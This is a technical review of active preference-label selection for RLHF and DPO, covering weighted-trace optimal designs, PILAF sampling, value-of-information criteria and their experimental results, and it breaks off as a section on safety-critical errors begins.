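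Suppose instead that errors in accuracy and courtesy add equally to regret, while errors in caution add a hundredth as much because the policy's answers hardly differ in caution. The best share of labels for each pair is then proportional to the square root of this weight, divided by the strength of the query. Pairs 1, 2 and 3 get 29%, 59% and 12% of the labels. To reach the same expected regret, the D-optimal design needs 1.3 times as many labels, the A-optimal design 1.8 times and the E-optimal design 3.7 times. This allocation still assigns some labels to caution, whereas the c-optimal design for two equally cautious policies assigned none.

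Rescaling the features changes W and M together and leaves tr(W M⁻¹) the same, so this criterion, unlike A-optimality, does not depend on the choice of units. It is also convex in the shares. The Frank–Wolfe method still works, with zᵢᵀM⁻¹WM⁻¹zᵢ in place of gᵢ and a different step size.

*Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues, 2015) derives an early version for a different loss. The learner requests labels for m examples from a large pool, then predicts the labels of the whole pool. The loss measures how much less probable the fitted model makes those labels than the true model does. The matrix that weights parameter errors is the pool's average Fisher information, I_U, and the expected loss is proportional to tr(I_Γ⁻¹I_U)/m, where I_Γ is the average information of the examples the learner samples. If the learner samples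 at random, the two matrices are equal and the trace is d, the number of parameters. A design is worth computing only if it brings the trace well below d.

Since I_Γ depends on the unknown θ, Chaudhuri and colleagues first estimate θ from a small random pilot batch and use the estimate to design the main batch. As a precaution, they draw a fraction m^(−1/6) of the main batch at random, which is about 22% for 10,000 labels. They prove that a single pilot is enough, because any other sampling distribution followed by maximum likelihood could improve on this design only by terms that vanish faster than 1/m.

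### The cost matrix under a KL penalty

For the KL-regularized objective J, Han and colleagues start from an exact identity. The regret of any policy π is

J(π⋆) − J(π) = β · E_x KL(π(·|x) ‖ π⋆(·|x)).

Take one prompt with two responses, and let p be the probability that the best policy π⋆ gives the first one. If the estimated reward difference is wrong by δ, training shifts the policy's log-odds by δ/β. A small shift u produces a KL divergence of about p(1 − p)u²/2, so

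regret ≈ p(1 − p)δ²/(2β).

With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, the regret is 0.0005 if p = 0.5 and only 0.00002 if p = 0.99. The same error causes 25 times as much regret when the best policy splits its probability evenly between the two responses.

The policy's p differs from the probability that a labeller prefers the first response. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.46 makes p = 0.99, although labellers would pick the better response only 61% of the time. A label on that pair carries almost as much information as a label on a pair with equal rewards, but it has little effect on the policy's behaviour on that prompt.

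With many responses and a linear reward, the cost matrix is

W = (1/2β) · E_x Cov_{y∼π⋆}[φ(x, y)],

the average covariance of the features among the best policy's own responses to a prompt. The criterion then amounts to the average uncertainty about the reward difference between two responses that π⋆ would itself give. It covers all such contests at once, whereas IDRL selects one contest between two policies at a time. In the pharmacy example, where every answer ends with the same advice, the covariance along that feature is zero, and so is the cost of misjudging the advice. A response that π⋆ almost never gives also adds almost nothing to W, which is a weakness if the response is dangerous and the reward error is too large for the approximation.

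### When the policy picks a single response

This derivation fails for a policy that always picks the top-scoring response. Suppose the first of two responses is better by 0.1 points. An error in the estimated difference lowers the policy's value only if it reverses the order of the two responses, and then by the full 0.1. At the true θ, the second derivative of the value is zero, so W is zero and cannot be used to rank designs. Whether the confidence interval for the difference crosses zero matters instead, as Zhao and Jun argue for ranking, so the gap-weighted designs of the previous section work better here.

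Extra labels also continue to help the KL-regularized policy after they have almost no benefit for the policy that picks one response. If the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.1, the policy that picks one response loses 0.016 points on average, and the KL-regularized policy, with β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, loses about 0.01. If the standard error falls to 0.02, the policy that picks one response loses less than a ten-millionth of a point, while the KL-regularized policy still loses 0.0004.

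The smooth problem turns into the discrete one as β shrinks. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes how a policy with a small KL penalty concentrates on the response with the highest reward. In the example, β = 0.01 would give the better response a probability of 99.995%. The squared-error formula holds only for errors well below β, so using it at this β would require a standard error of a few thousandths of a point.

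Such a concentrated policy is also tied to one trade-off between helpfulness, harmlessness and other qualities. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* proves that the policy is strictly suboptimal under any other trade-off with a different best response. A design that takes its W from this policy therefore gathers little information about responses that only another trade-off would favour.

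### Task-optimal exploration

The most complete theory of the criterion comes from control. *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) considers a system whose next state is a linear function of its current state and an input, plus random noise. A learner tries inputs with limited average energy for T steps, estimates the linear function, and commits to a controller. As with simple regret, only the performance of that final controller is measured. In the paper's main example, a good controller keeps the state near zero without using large inputs.

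They compute the excess cost of a controller that would be ideal for a slightly wrong model of the system. The second derivatives of this cost form a matrix H, which they call the model-task Hessian and which is twice the cost matrix W. Let Γ be the average information per step and σ² the noise variance. If exploration excites every direction of the system enough, a controller that treats the estimate as true has an excess cost of at most a constant times

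σ² log(d/δ) · tr(HΓ⁻¹)/T

with probability at least 1 − δ, plus terms that vanish faster. For any other way of turning the same data into a controller, there is a system close to the true one on which the expected excess cost is at least about (σ²/3) · tr(HΓ⁻¹)/T. The two bounds match up to constants and a logarithm.

So acting on the best estimate is close to optimal here, although it failed in Zhu and colleagues' problem with four responses. The results differ because Wagenmaker and colleagues assume that the data contain a minimum amount of information in every direction.

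Because H is unknown, their algorithm, TOPLE, works in rounds, each twice as long as the last, and designs each round using its current estimate of H. They prove that no exploration strategy with the same energy can improve on TOPLE by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

Two constructed examples show how much worse a design can perform when it ignores the task. Wagenmaker and colleagues compare TOPLE with exploration strategies that apply E- and A-optimality to Γ.

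In one example with d coordinates, the first keeps a fraction ρ of its value from one step to the next, and the others keep nothing. When ρ is close to one, inputs accumulate in the first coordinate, so even a small input produces a response that is easy to measure. The E- and A-type strategies therefore put most of their energy into the other coordinates, where information is harder to get. But disturbances also accumulate in the first coordinate, and most of the controller's cost arises there. TOPLE's excess cost grows as d²/(1 − ρ)². The A-type strategy adds a term of order d/(1 − ρ)^(5/2), and the E-type strategy adds one of order d/(1 − ρ)³. With ten coordinates and ρ = 0.999, if we ignore constants, the A-type strategy's excess cost is about 4 times TOPLE's, and the E-type strategy's is about 100 times TOPLE's. Both ratios grow without limit as ρ approaches one.

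The other example gives every coordinate the same dynamics but adds a large extra cost to one of them. The E- and A-type strategies treat the d coordinates as identical and divide the energy evenly, so the high-cost coordinate gets 1/d of it. TOPLE concentrates energy on that coordinate, and its excess cost is lower by a factor of at least d. Both examples show the same fault in designs that depend only on Γ, which are easy to justify when H has a similar shape to the identity but can be arbitrarily bad otherwise.

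Simulations of 60,000 steps reproduced these patterns, and TOPLE also did best on 15 systems with partly random matrices. The comparison gave the alternatives an advantage, because Wagenmaker and colleagues computed the alternatives' inputs from the true system, while TOPLE had to estimate it. They also prove that the conflict between cumulative and simple regret extends to control. If an algorithm's cumulative regret grows at the best possible rate, √T, the excess cost of its final controller falls no faster than 1/√T.

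These theorems assume numerical measurements with normal noise. Preference labels are binary, so the constants do not apply to them, but the criterion requires only a smooth loss and an estimate whose covariance is about M⁻¹/n.

### Choosing pairs for DPO

Han and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. A team samples a pool of responses to each prompt from the reference policy, draws n pairs from a design, buys the labels and runs DPO once. Their theorems assume the following:

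- Some parameter of the policy class reproduces the best policy exactly.
- The policy's scores and their first three derivatives stay within fixed limits.
- For every prompt, and every direction of θ that comparisons can identify, the pool contains two responses that differ by at least a fixed amount.
- The design gives some information in each of those directions.
- The expected DPO loss has a single minimizer.

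The assumption about every prompt is very strong. The differences among eight responses span at most seven directions, so the assumption fails for a linear policy with more than seven identifiable parameters. The proof appears to need the assumption to hold only on average over prompts, which is much easier to satisfy.

Let I be the Fisher information of the best policy, which for a linear policy is the average feature covariance from the formula for W. Let Σ be the design's information matrix without the Bradley–Terry weights, scaled by β². With enough labels, the regret of the DPO policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

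(C/n) · tr(IΣ⁺),

where Σ⁺ inverts Σ in the identifiable directions. For the lower bound, Han and colleagues draw the true parameter from a smooth prior distribution. The expected regret of any policy in the class that a team could fit to the labels is then at least

(β/2n) · E[tr(IΣ⁺)],

with the average taken over the prior. The upper bound works by limiting the parameter error, weighted by I. The lower bound works through the distance between policies instead, because with a nonlinear model two distant parameters may produce almost the same policy.

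Han and colleagues call these bounds matching because both contain the same trace and fall as 1/n, but their constants differ greatly. For a linear policy, C contains the number of identifiable dimensions divided by δ. With 128 dimensions and δ = 0.05, it is at least 40,000 times the constant in the lower bound, so the bounds alone cannot show that a design with half the trace gives lower regret. The approximation for large n better supports ranking designs by their trace, but it uses the Bradley–Terry weights, which Σ omits. As a result, even the design that minimizes tr(IΣ⁺) at the true parameter may assign too many labels to pairs with an obvious winner.

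The best policy is unknown before labelling, so the practical version substitutes the reference policy:

1. Take the last hidden state of the reference model as the features of each response.
2. Fit a linear function of these features to the model's log-probabilities, and turn it into a probability for each response in the pool.
3. Compute the average covariance of the features within a prompt under those probabilities. This is the estimate of I.
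4. Find the shares that minimize the trace with the Frank–Wolfe method, after adding a small multiple of the identity to the information matrix.
5. Sample pairs according to these shares.

Han and colleagues prove that this plug-in design is near-optimal if the best policy's parameter is close enough to the reference policy's. The ratio of its trace to the smallest possible trace approaches one as the distance shrinks. They don't quantify "close enough", and β matters a lot. With β = 0.1, the odds of producing a response rather than one that scores half a point lower increase by a factor of 148. The reference policy's typical responses may then not represent those of the trained policy well. The plug-in design is most reliable when training is meant to change the model only slightly.

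### What the tests of this design compared

In simulations that followed the theory exactly, the plug-in design did almost as well as the design computed from the true parameter. Uniform sampling over pairs needed more labels. Labeling pairs of responses that the reference policy often gives worked poorly. In a version with one table of items, a very uneven reference policy and similar rewards, extra labels of this kind brought little improvement.

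In one simulation, Han and colleagues compared their design with rival designs. The simulation had 12 features and 200 prompts with 16 responses each, and they repeated it 20 times on each of five random problems. Their design had the lowest average regret at every budget, 4–44% below Dope, the D-optimal method, and 58–61% below a version of ActiveDPO that chose all its pairs in one batch. The comparison with Dope is more informative, since ActiveDPO normally updates its choices and its responses in every round. Where the lead over Dope is only 4%, the cost matrix adds almost nothing, as one would expect when W has nearly the same shape as the D-optimal information matrix.

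The language-model tests used weaker baselines. On IMDb film reviews, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large with DPO and used a sentiment classifier as the reward. In the first test, they used the design to choose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses, and the baseline was the first 175 prompts. In the second, they used it to choose one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts, and the baseline was the first two responses. They trained policies with seven values of β, from 0.05 to 5, and repeated the first test 30 times and the second 80 times. In both tests, the design gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the baseline.

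The largest test used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with features reduced to 128 dimensions. Han and colleagues reported results for budgets of 50% and 60% of a pool of 160,800 existing pairs. GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers to 500 test prompts with the preferred answers in the data set. At all three sampling temperatures, models trained on the designed selection beat the preferred answers more often than models trained on the first pairs in the file did. At the 60% budget, the two selections must share at least a third of their pairs, which limits how much difference a design can make.

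These baselines were arbitrary selections rather than D-optimal designs or fresh random samples. If a file groups similar conversations together, its first half may be less varied than a random half, and almost any method that spreads its choices would then beat it. The tests show that the design beats arbitrary selection, but not whether weighting by cost helps a language model, because a D-optimal design would also have favoured long and varied comparison vectors. A run with the same features and the identity in place of I would help to separate the effect of the weighting from the effect of choosing such vectors.

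With two responses per prompt, as in the Anthropic data, the estimate of I is also less meaningful. It becomes an average of zzᵀ over the pool, weighted by how evenly the reference policy divides its probability between the two responses. The criterion is then close to the average prediction variance that Chaudhuri and colleagues minimize, and depends little on other responses the trained policy might give.

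### Changing how the responses are sampled

A team can also sample pairs at random but change the distribution that generates the responses. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) does this for a policy that has already had some preference training. Let π be the current policy and r its implicit reward from DPO. *PILAF* defines an optimistic version π⁺, proportional to π·exp(r), and a pessimistic version π⁻, proportional to π·exp(−r). Some pairs consist of two draws from π, and the rest consist of one draw from π⁺ and one from π⁻.

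This mixture corrects a distortion in DPO. A pair's effect on the DPO gradient depends on the difference between true and predicted preference probabilities, while its effect on J depends on the difference between true and predicted rewards. For small errors, the probability difference is the reward difference multiplied by p(1 − p), where p here is the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first response. DPO therefore learns slowly from lopsided pairs. The mixture compensates by multiplying each pair's ordinary sampling frequency by a factor proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). This factor is 5.3 times as large for a pair with a predicted winning probability of 95% as for an even pair. Feng and colleagues prove that the DPO gradient then points in the same direction as the gradient of J, apart from a second-order error.

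The same cancellation makes the information matrix proportional to the cost matrix when π is close to the best policy. The labels then give the most information where errors add most to regret, and the regret is of order d/n whatever the true reward is. Matching the two matrices does not minimize the weighted trace, although Feng and colleagues present it as statistically optimal. Suppose two features have equally strong queries, and errors in the first add 100 times as much regret as errors in the second. Matching gives the first feature 99% of the labels and a weighted trace of 2.02, the same as an even split. The best split, ten to one, gives 1.21. The method's advantages are a regret guarantee that holds for any true reward and the better gradient.

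The practical version, PILAF, uses ordinary draws for half the pairs and, for the rest, approximates π⁺ and π⁻ one token at a time. To sample from π⁺ with β = 0.1, it multiplies the current model's logits (the raw scores for each possible next token) by 1.1 and subtracts 0.1 times the reference model's logits. PILAF needs about one and a half times the usual computation per pair, but no extra labels.

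Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from Anthropic's data and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels. They tested a second round of DPO, run after collecting a full batch of labels, and online DPO, which collects new labels at every step. Best-of-8 sampling generates eight responses and compares the ones with the highest and lowest implicit reward. Hybrid sampling takes one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and uses a modified loss.

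| Sampling | Reward, second round | KL, second round | J, second round | J, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −6.42 |

In the second round, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training. Three quarters of its advantage in J over ordinary sampling came from staying closer to the reference policy, and the rest came from higher reward. As in the ActiveDPO tests, the same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results. None of the methods compared with PILAF was an optimal design.

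PILAF cannot improve the first batch of labels. Before any preference training, the current policy equals the reference policy, so the implicit reward is zero for every response and all three distributions are the same. Feng and colleagues therefore gave every method the same first round. Han and colleagues' design applies to that first batch, so a team could use it there and switch to PILAF for later rounds.

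## Value of information and the decisions an answer would change

The weighted trace criterion assumes that small reward errors cause small losses. Decision theory has a more general rule, which works for any set of options and for errors of any size. The value of information of a question is the expected value of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best decision now. For a preference query q with possible answers a,

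VOI(q) = Σₐ P(a | q) · max_π E[V(π) | a] − max_π E[V(π)],

where V(π) is the true value of policy π and E averages over the team's beliefs about the reward.

Suppose a team must choose between a brief and a detailed style for its assistant, and considers it equally likely that the detailed style is one point better or one point worse. With no label, it might as well keep the brief style. It then buys one label for a pair of responses that differ only in style. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better style wins 73% of the time. If the detailed response wins, the detailed style's expected lead is 0.46 points and the team switches. Otherwise it keeps the brief style and gains nothing. The detailed response has a 50% chance of winning, so the label is worth 0.23 points. A perfectly reliable label would be worth 0.5 points.

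The value of information is zero if the same policy would be best whatever the answer. In the pharmacy example, a label on the advice to read the leaflet would reduce parameter error, but it has no value of information because it would not change which policy is best.

### From decision analysis to preference elicitation

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* and a 1966 article by Ronald Howard. Researchers later applied it to cases where the unknown is what a person wants, as when a program has to recommend a film. For this application, *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), which chose each question by its value of information, and by Boutilier (2002), who treated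 the whole series of questions as one sequential decision problem.

When a program asks a person to choose between two items, its recommendation can depend on the answer. In 2010, Viappiani and Boutilier proved that asking the person to compare the recommendations that would follow from each answer is at least as valuable as asking the original question, provided people answer without error. This is because the person can take whichever recommendation they like better, which is at least as good as receiving the one the original question would have led to. Query iteration is a fast search method that repeats this replacement until the question stops changing. With Bradley–Terry answers, the replacement can lose some value, up to a limit that depends on how noisy the answers are.

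The theorem supports methods such as PSPL, which ask people to compare the behaviour of two candidate policies. That support is weaker when the candidates are so similar that people often pick the wrong one.

### A formula for two options

Let μ be the current estimate of the gap between two options. The estimate will change after the answer, and s is the standard deviation of the new estimate, as predicted beforehand. If beliefs are normal, the value of the question is

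sφ(μ/s) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/s),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. Only answers that would reverse the decision contribute to this value.

If the gap currently has a standard deviation of τ, and the answer is a number with noise of standard deviation σ, then s = τ²/√(τ² + σ²). This is smaller than τ unless the answer is perfect, when it equals τ, and it is zero when the answer is pure noise. The table compares two questions whose answers have the same noise, σ = 1.

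| Question | μ | τ | s | Value of information | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a clear favourite | 3 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.69 bits |
| About a tie | 0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.36 bits |

Expected information gain, which D-optimality maximizes when answers are linear with normal noise, is almost twice as high for the first question. But the second question has more than 500 times the value of information, because any answer to it breaks the tie, while an answer to the first would have to move the estimate by three standard deviations to change the decision. Vendrov and colleagues make the same criticism of information gain in recommender systems, where often only a small part of the information affects the recommendation.

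### Information gain and volume removal

Information gain avoids a mistake in an older rule called volume removal. For two options, volume removal maximizes 1 − P² − (1 − P)², where P is the learner's predicted probability that the first option wins. This is largest when P is one half. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that two identical options always reach this maximum, although the answer gives no information about θ. Their example is a car that asks whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

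Expected information gain subtracts the person's own uncertainty from the learner's:

gain = H(answer) − E_θ[H(answer | θ)],

where H is entropy. For identical options, both terms are one bit and the gain is zero. If half of the plausible values of θ make the first option a certain winner and the other half make the second a certain winner, the gain is a full bit. Information gain therefore favours questions that people can answer reliably. It still ignores whether anyone will act on the answer.

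### Looking one question ahead

The definition of value of information covers a single question followed by a decision, so it can understate a question's value when the team could ask more. Suppose option B trails option A by one point, and each answer moves the estimate up or down by 0.6 with equal probability. After one answer, B trails by 0.4 or 1.6. The team picks A in both cases, so the question is worth nothing under this definition. But two answers in B's favour would put B ahead by 0.2. This happens a quarter of the time, so the two questions together are worth 0.05 points.

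A team can also stop if the first answer goes against B. It then asks 1.5 questions on average, and the plan is worthwhile if each question costs less than 0.033. A team that looks only one question ahead never asks the first one. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, regard this as normal, since one more data point usually doesn't change which option looks best.

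One remedy is to value several answers together, using a method known as the knowledge gradient. Suppose A leads by one point, the gap has a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 5. By the formula above, one answer is worth about six billionths of a point, while 25 answers together are worth 0.025 points, or 0.001 each.

Krueger and colleagues also propose a rule that needs less computation. It estimates how many consecutive answers would make the second-best option look as good as the best, and continues asking only if their total cost is below a set multiple of the expected loss from deciding now. In bandit simulations with 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the alternatives, but it was more robust to changes in the cost of a question.

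### Computing the value and deciding when to stop

To calculate the value of asking about one pair of items, a program has to find the best decision after each possible answer, so checking every pair is slow when there are many items. In one of Vendrov and colleagues' tests, 1,682 films formed 1.4 million pairs, and an exhaustive search took more than a day. Their method treats items as points in a continuous space and improves a pair by gradient ascent. It then replaces the pair with real items, using the swap from Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem. With a million books, the fastest version chose a question in about one second.

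With simulated users, the exhaustive search reduced regret the most over the first two questions, but it was not the best method over a whole series. It took six questions to bring regret from just under 0.3 to 0.03, no fewer than the best gradient method. Under a much simpler rule, the program draws two users at random from its beliefs and asks for a comparison between their favourite films. This took five questions. A search limited to the five films with the highest expected value did best on the first question but took nine to reach the same level. Vendrov and colleagues attribute this to looking only one question ahead. If their result carries over to preference labels, a team loses little by using a good heuristic instead of computing the value exactly.

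Value of information is measured in units of reward, so a team can subtract the cost of a question from it and stop when no question, or short series of questions, is worth its cost. The gain applies to every response the policy gives. If one point of reward is worth a cent and the assistant will answer ten million prompts, the question about the clear favourite is worth about $40 and the question about the tie is worth about $20,000.

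Information gain has no such natural scale. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question from the number of bits it is expected to yield, and stop when even the best question falls below zero. This requires deciding how many bits make a question worth asking, whatever the bits are about. They offer a proof that this stopping rule is optimal, which works for any list of questions fixed in advance because questions asked together never yield more information than the sum of what each would yield alone. But if the next question can depend on the last answer, the rule may stop too early, since a question that looks uninformative can reveal which later one is worth asking.

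### When the beliefs are wrong

Value of information is sensitive to overconfidence. Suppose a team believes option A leads by one point. If the gap has a standard deviation of 1, a perfect answer is worth 0.083 points. If the team wrongly puts the standard deviation at 0.3, the answer appears to be worth 0.00003 points, about 2,500 times less. The same mistake reduces the information gain from an answer with unit noise by only a factor of eight. An overconfident team that relies on value of information will therefore stop asking questions, and without more answers it cannot discover its mistake.

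A team can protect itself by choosing some of its labels at random, as Chaudhuri and colleagues do for a different reason, or by making its beliefs less certain. The mean of the prior also matters. In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests with a large penalty for asking questions, an agent that never asked did remarkably well. They attribute this to the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic prior about rewards.

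### Asking only when it matters

The clearest test with people comes from Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*. A simulated car on a busy motorway had to learn its passenger's preferred speed and lane while driving. Myers and colleagues first trained policies for 100 different sets of preferences. The car then repeated these steps:

1. Keep a probability for each set of preferences, given the passenger's answers so far.
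2. For every pair of its five actions, such as slowing down and moving to the right, compute the value of asking which one the passenger prefers.
3. Ask the most valuable question if its value exceeds a threshold, and update the probabilities.

Twenty-two people tried this method and two others. In one, the car asked whenever the value of its best action was uncertain, and in the other it asked at random moments. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the car had asked at the important decision points.

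| Rule | Questions | Repeated questions | Deviation from preferred speed | Rating for timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 8.24 | 0 | 7.9% | 5.32 |
| Uncertainty | 10.33 | 8.51 | 14.7% | 4.00 |
| Random | 8.81 | 1.03 | 11.3% | 4.23 |

The uncertainty rule mostly repeated its questions, because the value of an action can stay uncertain after the passenger has made clear which action is best. The small difference in the number of questions between the first and last rows means little, since Myers and colleagues had tuned all three methods in simulation to ask about equally often, so the better driving is stronger evidence. In a separate grid world, the uncertainty rule did worse than asking at random. The agent was very unsure where its goal was, but from most positions every goal was about equally easy to reach, so it asked when the answer made little difference.

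Myers and colleagues simplify by valuing each action as if the passenger's preferences would be known from the next moment on, which is too optimistic, and by assuming that the car will ask no further questions, which is too pessimistic. They suggest that these errors partly cancel, because the car would ask again when different possible preferences would call for different actions.

The order of the calculation also matters. The formula printed in the paper finds the best action for each possible set of preferences and then averages. This gives every question a value of exactly zero, because a car that already acted on the true preferences would gain nothing by asking. The paper's text correctly describes averaging over the preferences first and then choosing an action.

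Krueger and colleagues tested agents that receive a fixed penalty each time they observe a reward. In one environment, shaped like a long Y, every route passes through the same corridor, so only the rewards at the two ends are worth observing. Agents that estimated the value of information avoided most observations in the corridor and did better than the other methods. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, they earned more reward but made so many observations that they did worse overall. They may have observed too often because they used the value of learning a reward exactly, which is higher than the value of one noisy observation.

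### Maximum-regret queries

In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) look for the worst mistake that is still plausible. Their robot draws many possible weight vectors and finds the best path for each. Let P be the best path under weights w and Q the best path under weights w′. The regret of P under w′ is its cost under w′ divided by the lowest possible cost under w′. The robot adds the regret of P under w′ to the regret of Q under w, multiplies the sum by the probabilities of w and w′, and shows the person the pair of paths with the highest result.

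This takes much less computation than value of information, because the robot doesn't have to work out its best decision after each possible answer. But the score is not an expected gain, so a team can't compare it with the cost of a question. Adding the same constant to every cost also changes the ratio, even though it doesn't change anyone's preferences.

Wilde and colleagues compared the method with information gain on three simulated tasks, with 200 runs of ten questions each. They measured weight error, a form of parameter error, and path error, the percentage by which the cost of the robot's path exceeded that of the best path.

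- In a driving task with four features, information gain led to lower weight error, but the two methods did equally well on path error.
- In a version with more features, the median path error after ten questions was about 5% with information gain. With maximum regret, the mean and median were already close to zero after eight questions.
- For a mobile robot with 19 weights, maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions. With information gain, the mean path error was still about 15% after eight. Weight error was equally poor for both.

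Maximum regret also produced easier questions. In the first task, the simulated person answered correctly with an average probability of 94% under maximum regret and 84% under information gain. Two paths are usually easy to tell apart when each would be a costly mistake if the other were right. The people in these tests were all simulated, and their errors depended only on the difference in cost. Real people may find two long paths hard to compare for other reasons.

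### Answers that matter later

Value of information depends on which decisions a team includes in the calculation. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is training an assistant to buy flights. The best training flight for her costs $7, has no stops and leaves during the day. The assistant already picks it, so a question about overnight flights would not change its choice. But Alice would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, and on a later trip the assistant buys a cheap overnight flight that she dislikes. The paper's method chooses questions by information gain and asks her to compare a $6 flight with an $8 one. Neither is the best available, but her answer reveals how much she dislikes flying overnight.

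IDRL has the same weakness and the same remedy. If a team can roughly predict the later decisions, it can average V(π) over them, which gives the question about overnight flights a positive value. Otherwise, information gain is the safer rule.

Wilde and colleagues tested how well errors in one situation predict errors in another. In the first driving task, path error in new scenes had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the training scene, but only 0.28 with weight error. In the larger driving task, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. For the mobile robot, neither measure predicted path error in new scenes. Learning about one decision helps with another only if both depend on the same features, and here each weight concerned one area of the building, while a new route passed through different areas.

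### Ensemble disagreement and borrowed names

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues described value of information as the ideal basis for choosing which comparisons to collect, but they used disagreement between reward models instead. They trained three models on random resamples of the labels, drew ten times as many pairs of video clips as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They called this a "crude approximation" and reported that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance".

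Disagreement between models measures uncertainty. Three models may disagree about clips that no good policy would ever produce, or about two clips that are almost equally good. The answer would do little to improve the policy in either case.

Later papers blur the distinction between information gain and value of information. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes disagreement as a crude approximation of optimal information gain, although Christiano and colleagues had named expected value of information as the ideal. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) uses either disagreement or information gain "as the estimated value of information". Neither quantity measures an answer's effect on a decision, so the term doesn't guarantee that a paper's formula compares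 the best decision before and after the answer.

Shin and colleagues' results are still useful as a test of disagreement. Over three runs per task, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement led to better policies than random choice on 14 of 16 simulated tasks, though several of the leads were around one percentage point or less. Shin and colleagues had singled out five of the 16 tasks as suitable for testing reward learning, so the choice of labels may matter little on the other 11. Choosing by disagreement did better than random choice on four of the five. On the fifth, which involved merging traffic, it scored 89 against 110 for random choice, although Shin and colleagues write in their discussion that it did better on all five.

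The method of estimating uncertainty mattered at least as much as the rule. When Shin and colleagues measured disagreement using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, choosing by that measure did worse than choosing at random on four of the five tasks.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

The survey by Liu and colleagues lists posterior variance, predictive entropy and expected information gain as common rules for choosing labels as they arrive. All three measure uncertainty. The design by Han and colleagues, which minimizes the weighted trace, is closer to value of information because it ranks pairs by their effect on the final policy. If beliefs about θ are normal with covariance Σ, the expected regret under a KL penalty is about tr(WΣ). One answer with comparison vector z and unit noise lowers this by about

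zᵀΣWΣz / (1 + zᵀΣz),

which is the value of information of that answer. With W = ccᵀ, it becomes the rule that IDRL uses for a contest between two policies.

The KL penalty also makes it safer to look only one question ahead. Unless β is very small, almost every answer changes the trained policy a little and so has some value, whereas with options A and B the calculated value was zero.

Other methods lie between information gain and value of information. *VISTA* (2026) describes a system that learns a user's values from a few survey questions and uses them to steer a language model. The system chooses questions by how much information they provide about the user's answers to a set of target questions, and disregards uncertainty that doesn't affect those answers. It stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the best initial one. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling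 for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) combines uncertainty about the reward in a situation with how likely the policy is to reach that situation. *QUIVER* (2026) divides value of information by cost to choose between types of question in an optimization problem with several objectives. It suggests that RLHF teams could do the same, for instance by paying for more detailed questions late in training, when the responses are all good and hard to tell apart.

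Dong and colleagues use a language model to compute the value of information for questions that an assistant could ask its user before acting. The model lists what the user might want, with probabilities, and simulates the user's answer to each candidate question. It then subtracts a fixed penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no question's value exceeds the penalty. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, flight choices and online shopping, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned the alternatives separately for each condition.

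The results depended on the cost of asking a question. The results below come from a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash that mixed two tasks, guessing animals (worth 1 point each) and diagnosing diseases (worth 10 points each).

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

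At a cost of 0.20, the best alternative was to ask nothing. With accurate beliefs, the method would do at least as well on average, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. It did worse, which suggests that the model overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where ten times as much was at stake.

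## Choosing comparisons to catch safety-critical errors

A team can pick the best available policy and still not know whether it is safe. The weighted trace criterion and value of information, as used so far, count harm only to the extent that it lowers average value, and a rare harm barely lowers it. To catch a safety-critical error, a team has to find out whether some response exceeds a safety limit, which can require quite different labels from those that help raise average value.

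### The ranking of designs reverses

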